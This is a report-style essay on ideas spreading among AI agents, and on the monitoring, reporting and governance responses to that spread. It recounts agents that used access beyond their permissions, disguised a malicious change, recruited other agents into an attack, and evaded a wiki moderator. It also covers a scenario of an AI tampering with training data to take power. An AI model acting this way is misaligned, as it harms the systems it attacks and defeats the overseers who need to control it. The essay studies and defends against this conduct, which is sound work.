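The agents had worked out a way to produce the right answer to any task, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. OpenAI ran no such check, so by the agents' own standards they could have cheated successfully without the attack. The agent that started the board passed this false belief to its successor, much as errors spread through the teams in *From Spark to Fire*. But many agents read the published paper on ExploitGym and could also have got the belief from there, so it isn't clear how much of its spread was due to contagion.

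The share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90% on 11 July, after one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and they joined because they expected it to help the group. Some recruited others, pressing those with little budget left into running experiments that could ruin their own tasks. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments from one coordinator, directly or through others.

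Delegation of this kind resembles a memetic trojan in that agents pass instructions to other agents, which pass them on again. But the instructions changed with each recipient's role, and nobody has shown that any single message caused its own continued spread. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain much of their willingness to do so. A fair test would be to give copies of the same model the board's messages without an unsolvable task and see whether they still joined.

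Growth figures can't settle the question either. OpenAI launched more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, so the number of participants rose partly because there were more agents to find the board. A reproduction number estimated from that rise would have been too high.

The decline is equally hard to interpret. Activity dropped on 12 July after many runs ended at the same moment, including those of all eleven agents that the investigators' software had picked out as the attack's main coordinators. Many ordinary participants also stopped then, so the drop doesn't show that quarantining a few central agents would be enough to stop such an attack.

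### Investigators who relied on agents

The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to delegate most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost about $400,000 in model use over six days. About 5% of the agents involved in the incident ran on the same model. The reading agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they studied. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted a malicious change to a Hugging Face project under a harmless description, and a reading agent's summary did not make the deception clear. A second reading agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

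The investigators found no sign that the reading agents lied, but they weren't confident they would have noticed lying. Poor judgement would explain what happened as well as infection would, but the case is still a real example of the risk in having a model audit copies of itself.

OpenAI also chose the investigation's dates, excluded its own safeguards from the scope and could remove non-public information from the published account. The investigators say that, apart from redactions they marked, nothing important to their conclusions is missing.

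### Messages on a public wiki

A separate group of agents left messages on DSEWiki, a German programmers' site that had been little used in recent years. Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers published an account of the activity on 4 September 2026. The agents were doing timed web research tasks and apparently had permission to read the web but not to write to it. According to Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026), the researchers found about 18,000 posts in which agents shared answers, research results and ways around their restrictions.

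The timeline below combines Xinhua's account with that of Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*.

- On 11 May, agents tried to edit a different public wiki.
- On 24 May, they first posted successfully to DSEWiki.
- On 2 June, a human moderator noticed the posts and cleaned them up as spam.
- On 16 June, large-scale exchange of answers began, with about 13,000 edits over the next week.
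- On 19 June, agents noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and began to make backup copies with names that came last.
- On 22 June, activity stopped. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down.
- On 1 and 2 July, there was one more burst of edits on another topic.

The moderator noticed the spam after nine days but could not have known that it was part of something larger. Von Arx and her colleagues recognised it only in late August, while searching the web for unauthorised agent activity. Reuters, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that OpenAI officials had learned of it weeks before the account appeared. OpenAI initially said that it could not respond to a report it hadn't been able to review.

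The evidence that OpenAI was involved is strong but indirect. About 98.5% of the agents' edits came from IP addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, and about half of the agents chose names that suggested a link to OpenAI. The researchers also recorded visits from OpenAI's own IP addresses.

OpenAI was in the best position to catch this early, because it could have checked outgoing traffic for any attempt to write to a website. The wiki's operator could have noticed a quiet site suddenly receiving almost 1,900 edits a day from one cloud provider. Once the operator did notice, it deleted pages one by one, which was a weak response because the agents could watch and save copies elsewhere. Suspending all new edits first would have given them no time to do so.

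Outside investigators soon found more sites. Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* describes six sets of findings, each putting the number of additional sites above ten. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18. Many investigators searched for strings of text, usernames or obscure questions that had also appeared on DSEWiki. This worked well because the agents had left identical strings in several places. Sites where the agents worded their messages differently would be harder to find, so the counts are probably too low. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers were still finding new sites a week later.

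OpenAI told Reuters that it was reviewing agent activity more broadly and had not found anything else that matched the Hugging Face attack in severity or scale. Researchers quoted by Fortune (2026) believe the wiki agents were a different group from the attackers, partly because they had permission to use the web.

The wiki also looks like coordination, because agents that saw a question early posted answers, and agents that received the same question later used them. That shows agents influencing one another, but the posts were useful to their readers and didn't need to persuade them to adopt a new goal. It is unclear how so many agents found the same obscure site. They might have learned of it from one another, or training might have taught many copies the same habit. Willison raises reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, as one possibility. If that was the cause,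 removing every message would not have removed the habit.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, worries that channels like these could make it easier for AI systems to develop misaligned goals of their own. The concern is reasonable because a board that agents built to share answers could later carry a memetic trojan to everyone who reads it. The public posts don't show that this happened. Von Arx and her colleagues had no access to the agents' private reasoning and describe their analysis as preliminary.

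### What an archive of posts can miss

Moltbook is an obvious place to look for self-spreading ideas because its posts are public. Microsoft Research mentions that an early agents-only network, which appears to be Moltbook, filled with spam and scams soon after its launch. Spam shows that someone is trying to influence agents, but not that the agents pass it on.

To measure spread, a researcher would first count attempts by searching the archive for posts containing requests to save or repeat a text. The researcher would then look for later posts with similar content from accounts that could have read the first ones. Neither step would detect agents that adopt an idea without posting about it. For instance, an agent might write the idea into its identity file and pass it on by email, or carry out a behaviour that never appears on the site.

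If an idea infected 50 agents and each had a 5% chance of posting a recognisable copy, the archive would contain two or three copies on average, with about an 8% chance of containing none. A researcher could easily mistake those few copies for separate attempts by the original poster. An archive with no visible spread is therefore good evidence against a large outbreak that travels through near-identical posts, but weak evidence against one that travels mostly through files or private messages. Papadopoulos and colleagues' mock social network gives some reason to expect little spread through posts alone.

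Accounts run by people cause the opposite error. A person can write posts under an agent's name, tell an agent exactly what to post, or register many agents at once. If one person posts the same text from ten accounts, it may look as if the idea passed from one agent to another nine times. Posting times can help tell people and agents apart, because an agent that a timer wakes at fixed intervals should post more regularly than a person. But a person's script can be just as regular, and an agent can post irregularly if its owner often gives it extra tasks.

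The number of names is also a poor guide to the number of agents. The posts on DSEWiki came from 3,700 self-given names, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, but an agent can change its name at any time. An operator that knows who owns each account can at least count owners instead of accounts and treat a cluster of similar posts from one owner as a single source.

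### How long to keep watching

These cases unfolded at very different speeds.

| Case | Interval | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's planted message | First agent to the end of the chain | More than 12 minutes |
| OpenAI's internal board | First new runs after the messages were erased to renewed contact | Less than a day |
| OpenAI's internal board | First message on the main board to the first data taken from Hugging Face | About 54 hours |
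| DSEWiki | Moderator's first clean-up to the surge | 14 days |
| DSEWiki | End of the main activity to the last burst | 9 days |

A daily review would have been too late to stop the message at Microsoft but early enough to interrupt the plans on OpenAI's board. An operator who stopped watching the wiki after one quiet week would have missed the surge in June and the burst in July.

Some agents in the OpenAI incident lost their recent memory when the software reset their machines, but their messages stayed on the board. After 13 July, a later group of agents found the board and adopted the earlier group's method of signing messages. A monitor that watched only the original agents would have missed this spread.

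How long operators keep monitoring should therefore depend on how often agents open the places where content might remain. If an overlooked document has a 20% chance of being opened on any day, then after two weeks without a new case there is only about a 4% chance that it is still unopened. If the daily chance of opening is 5%, it takes 59 days for that chance to fall below 5%. An operator can estimate these rates from ordinary access logs, and should restart the count of days whenever someone finds another copy.

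## Who could run these defences, and whether they are worth their cost

Experiments can measure how well a defence works, but they can't settle who should run it or how much to spend on it. The material on those questions is mostly argument and expert proposals. The experiments on spread also don't show how likely a damaging outbreak is in a given year, and much of the disagreement about cost is about that likelihood.

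### Values that build up in memory

One argument for preparing early is that a harmful idea could spread without an attacker. Alex Mallen made this argument for Redwood Research in May 2025. He imagines an AI system that in some situations dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. This usually has trivial effects, but occasionally the system writes a prominent note in a memory that people can't read, to make later instances of itself care more about the subject. Over time the concern could grow strong enough for the system to try to take power over the developer, for instance by secretly tampering with future models' training data.

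Mallen thinks the desire for long-term influence is especially likely to spread, because an AI system that has it has a reason to make future instances want the same thing. A system that just prefers short file names doesn't have that reason.

An audit before release may miss the problem because there is little to find yet. If a system writes such a note once in a million tasks, an audit of 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of catching one, but a deployment of 100 million tasks would produce about 100. The developer could build a large artificial memory for the audit, but this may not reproduce the long process in which some notes survive and others disappear.

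The post proposes several countermeasures:

| Countermeasure | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|
| Regularly ask the AI system whether its memory shows signs of such spread | It may not report a value that it has come to share |
| Repeat audits throughout the deployment | They take substantial resources, and the auditors may be busy with the next model |
| Keep separate memories, delete them regularly or run some agents without any | Agents lose some of the benefit of memory |
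| Have a copy of the same model, without the memories, monitor the system | It uses more computation and may lack the context to recognise a bad action |
| Keep memory in readable text | This may be uncompetitive, and readable text can still carry a hidden message |

Mallen expects that questioning the system, repeating audits and adding a monitor without memory could remove much of the risk with little loss in the system's capabilities. These measures could still be expensive and take a lot of staff time. He also suggests tracking how often agents refer to a memory, although they would refer often to a useful one too.

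He calls the risk speculative, and he expected research on it to become more productive once models used long-term memory better. Since then, OpenAI's agents have used a shared software store to pass later agents a false belief and a method of signing messages. That resembles one of the routes he describes, but it doesn't show a rare value becoming common.

### Testing what models pass on

Under a 2026 proposal, developers or an independent organisation would test models for their tendency to spread ideas. The testers would set up realistic groups of agents that run businesses, review research, write code or post on a copy of a social network. During normal work, one or more agents would introduce a phrase, idea or political position, and the testers would track how far it spread. If falsehoods and antisocial ideas spread, the developer should treat the model as unsafe to release.

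The test is a good idea, since it would measure each new model's chance of infection with many kinds of content. The pass mark is harder to defend, because some falsehood will probably spread among agents of any model, so a strict rule could block every release. Comparing a new model with its predecessor on the same ideas, and investigating any large increase, would be more workable. Someone would also have to decide which ideas are antisocial. A short test would also miss a value that takes months to build up, as would the audits that Mallen criticises.

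### How large the danger is now

Papadopoulos and colleagues think the present threat is limited. Self-spreading content designed for a specific goal is fairly expensive to produce, and it may fail or work on only one model. Harmful content also has to get past a model's training, so general work against jailbreaks helps. Attackers often have easier options. In the researchers' tests, a short warning stopped the spread. The researchers also looked at real activity on Moltbook and found several attempts but no evidence of very successful spread.

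Attackers' general habits support this view. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what reports of attacks on agents should contain. It cites studies in which attackers overwhelmingly preferred phishing, stolen passwords and tampered software to sophisticated attacks on a particular model. It still recommends preparing for the sophisticated attacks because they could do great harm.

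The claim about cost now looks weaker, because *Share-Borne AI Virus* found working text for two models cheaply, though with help from an outside service. The warning is also less reassuring in a network with many owners, because some of them won't have added it.

More importantly, cost and easier alternatives only discourage attackers, so they make no difference to a value that an agent develops itself. The warning to be suspicious of other agents' ideas might not help either, because a note in an agent's own memory looks like its own earlier judgement. But Redwood Research's scenario had no clear real example behind it, so it is a reason to watch long-lived agents more closely but doesn't show that they are already infected.

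Papadopoulos and colleagues also give reasons why the danger may grow. Inside a company, an attacker may have to spread content through several agents to reach one with valuable permissions. On the internet, self-spreading content can enter parts of the network that ordinary spam wouldn't reach, and it is harder to remove once many agents have it. Ideas could also get into the text used to train later models. The researchers don't know whether agents' ability to persuade one another will improve faster than their ability to resist persuasion.

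Whether a defence is worth its cost depends heavily on the chance of an outbreak. As a rough example, suppose a contagion monitor costs $300,000 a year and would halve the damage from an outbreak that costs $5 million. The monitor pays for itself only if the chance of such an outbreak is above 12% a year. For an equally effective defence that costs $3,000, the threshold is only 0.12%. This favours adding warnings, locking identity files and keeping memory readable now, leaving aside any loss of cooperation that warnings cause. A full monitor is easier to justify where powerful agents sit several hops inside a network, or where the same logs also help investigate ordinary break-ins.

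### Four possible operators

| Operator | What it can see | What it can stop | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company, in its own network | Its agents' messages, files, memory and actions | It can cut links, lock files and restore old copies | Employees' privacy, limits on keeping data, reluctance to expose its own failures |
| A platform | Posts, votes and messages on its site | It can hold posts and suspend accounts, but can't clean agents' files | Private messages, uncertain identities |
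| A model provider | Text that its models read and write for many customers | It can refuse requests, suspend customers and train later models to resist | Customers' trade secrets, contracts and data-protection law |
| An independent body | Whatever others report | Nothing directly, unless a law gives it powers | Commercial secrecy and fear of lawsuits |

A company usually has the best view of its own agents. Uber's system traces a prompt through the agent's reasoning and tool use to the result, according to ITmedia's *「AIエージェントはモデルだけじゃない」 NVIDIAらが説く“エージェント防御”の勘所と共有の仕組み*. The system covers 30,000 devices and more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. To detect contagion, a company would also have to connect these traces wherever one agent reads another's output.

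Having access doesn't guarantee that anyone notices a problem in time. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a model under test at Anthropic sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic didn't detect it until late September.

The law also gives companies reasons both to keep logs and to delete them. The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, though the EU has postponed its high-risk requirements until at least December 2027. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that six months may be too short to catch an attack that builds up slowly, and that the Act doesn't specify that logs must include memory writes. Data-protection law requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need. A company could keep the record of which agents read which items for longer than the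 text itself. Investigators could then still trace an outbreak, but they might no longer be able to read what had spread.

A platform sees agents from more owners, but it may not know who those owners are. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) reports that Moltbook's roughly 1.5 million registered accounts belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. A platform can still do a lot by finding the right owner. An assessment of Moltbook's first 72 hours found 506 prompt injections, and one actor was responsible for most of the injection activity that researchers observed. But any extra data a platform collects could leak. Moltbook's poorly secured database exposed private messages and almost 35,000 owners' email addresses.

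A model provider could notice the same strange note in the prompts of two companies that never share logs. It could train its next model to resist the content, which would protect customers who had never heard of it. But the provider can't see the parts of a chain that run on a rival's model or an open model on someone's own computer. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that open models and agents urgently need independent incident reporting. Customers may also object to their provider searching confidential work for suspicious ideas, especially if the provider competes with them.

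These limits suggest dividing the work. Companies would monitor their own agents, platforms and providers would look for patterns across agents with different owners, and an independent body would compare what they found.

### Sharing reports

A draft scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would do some of that comparing. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) asked for public comments on it in August. Contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and other organisations wrote the draft and modelled it on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. No single company would control the findings, and SAFE could publish shared rules for detecting attacks.

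Under the proposed timetable described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. They would publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and report on repairs within 90 days. Government agencies could attend only as "non-controlling observers".

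This timetable suits learning from an outbreak better than stopping one. The draft also focuses on agents that enter other organisations' systems without permission, expose confidential information or keep probing a target after their operator becomes suspicious. Agents that willingly spread an idea may do none of these things until its hidden behaviour appears, so the spread would have to count as a near miss to be reported. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails would otherwise go unreported. He also says that agent failures often have "no signature to match". Content that includes instructions to copy it exactly is a partial exception, since a shared rule could search for its wording.

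US agencies published voluntary guidance in October 2026 that also covers near misses. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. Hoefer notes that the definition excludes incidents caused primarily by an adversary directing the agent, for example through prompt injection. A planted memetic trojan would probably not qualify, though the same idea might if an agent had come up with it. An operator that finds infected agents may not know whether the idea was planted, so a reporting scheme should accept both kinds of incident.

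Mandatory reporting rules also have gaps. California officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that the EU's duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems depends on harm. A network full of infected agents that had not yet caused harm would therefore not trigger this duty. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and internal use, specifying which data developers must preserve, and requiring independent investigations of serious cases.

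A report on a memetic trojan would need enough detail to reconstruct each hop. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) ask for activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools. Pustozerova and colleagues add records of memory reads and writes, messages between agents, and who delegated a task to whom.

Detailed reports are risky for the companies that write them. Hoefer observes that an honest account of what failed, and when engineers knew about it, would also help someone suing the company. SAFE offers no formal legal protection. GovAI recommends trying out such protection, and Pustozerova and colleagues point to EU aviation rules, which require reporting but treat it non-punitively and remove identifying details. Protection should cover only the report. If it also covered the underlying negligence, a company could avoid responsibility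 by reporting first.

The reports could also spread the ideas they describe. If agents with tools and memory help analyse the reports, any report that includes the original content could infect another agent. The body that collects reports would have to keep that content separate and let only isolated models read it.

### When the idea is worth spreading

Suppose a museum's agent discovers that a dealer is selling stolen paintings and asks other museums' agents to pass on a warning. A contagion monitor would detect one source, many similar copies and a request to repeat the message. Corrections and criticism of the network's operator can spread the same way, as the privacy manifesto did on Microsoft's platform.

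Suppressing such messages can even help an infection spread, because warnings from other agents can lead infected agents to clean their files, as happened in *Mind Viruses*. In an invented example, each infected agent infects 0.8 others a day, owners clean half the infected agents each day, and warnings lead another half to clean themselves. The reproduction number is 0.8 / (0.5 + 0.5), or 0.8, and the outbreak dies out. If a monitor blocks 30% of infections but also blocks all the warnings, the reproduction number rises to 0.56 / 0.5, or about 1.1, and the outbreak grows. A monitor's operator should therefore count the cures it prevents as well as the infections it prevents.

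A monitor also gives its operator power over which ideas agents can share. Agents often write on behalf of people, so blocking an agent's message can silence its owner. If the dealer advertised on the platform, the platform could hold back the museum's warning and blame the monitor. The example from Redwood Research raises a similar problem, because Mallen acknowledges that the AI system's motives might be justifiable. A developer could cite the danger of a takeover to justify removing every mention of AI welfare, including criticism that people would want to hear.

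An unmonitored network isn't neutral either, because it may give the power to whoever runs the most accounts. Tran warns that a few people with many agents can create the appearance of consensus faster than anyone can check who is behind it.

A better answer is to let spread trigger closer attention, and to require evidence of harm or concealment before anything stronger. Concealment here means that the content asks agents to hide something from their owners or disguises what it makes them do. A possible set of rules, which would need testing, is:

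| What the monitor finds | Response |
|---|---|
| Spread alone | Record it and keep watching |
| Spread and concealment | Hold further copies until a person has examined them |
| Spread and serious harm, such as leaked data | Block copies immediately and have a person review the decision the same day |

These rules would let the museum's warning through. They would also let through the custom of praising steam railways, until someone noticed the hidden rule about skipping ownership checks. Leaving harmless ideas alone means accepting that delay. Concealment is also an imperfect sign of harm, since an agent may have good reason to keep a whistleblower's name secret.

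Appeals would catch some of the remaining mistakes. The operator would have to tell the owner what it had blocked and why, and someone the operator doesn't control should decide the appeal. But explaining every decision in full would help attackers learn what the monitor detects, so the owner might get only a general reason while the person deciding the appeal sees the evidence.

Outsiders could use logs to check the operator for bias, for example by comparing how often it blocked criticism of itself with how often it blocked similar criticism of others. People should approve severe actions, such as erasing an agent's memory or suspending a whole group, before they happen. A short quarantine can start automatically, because the operator can reverse it.

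An independent body could publish detection rules and let each owner decide whether to apply them, so that no single operator would control the whole network. This arrangement is weak at clean-up, because infected agents may reinfect one another unless their owners pause them together. Owners could agree in advance to let one operator pause messages for a fixed period, such as 48 hours, and require someone else to approve any extension.
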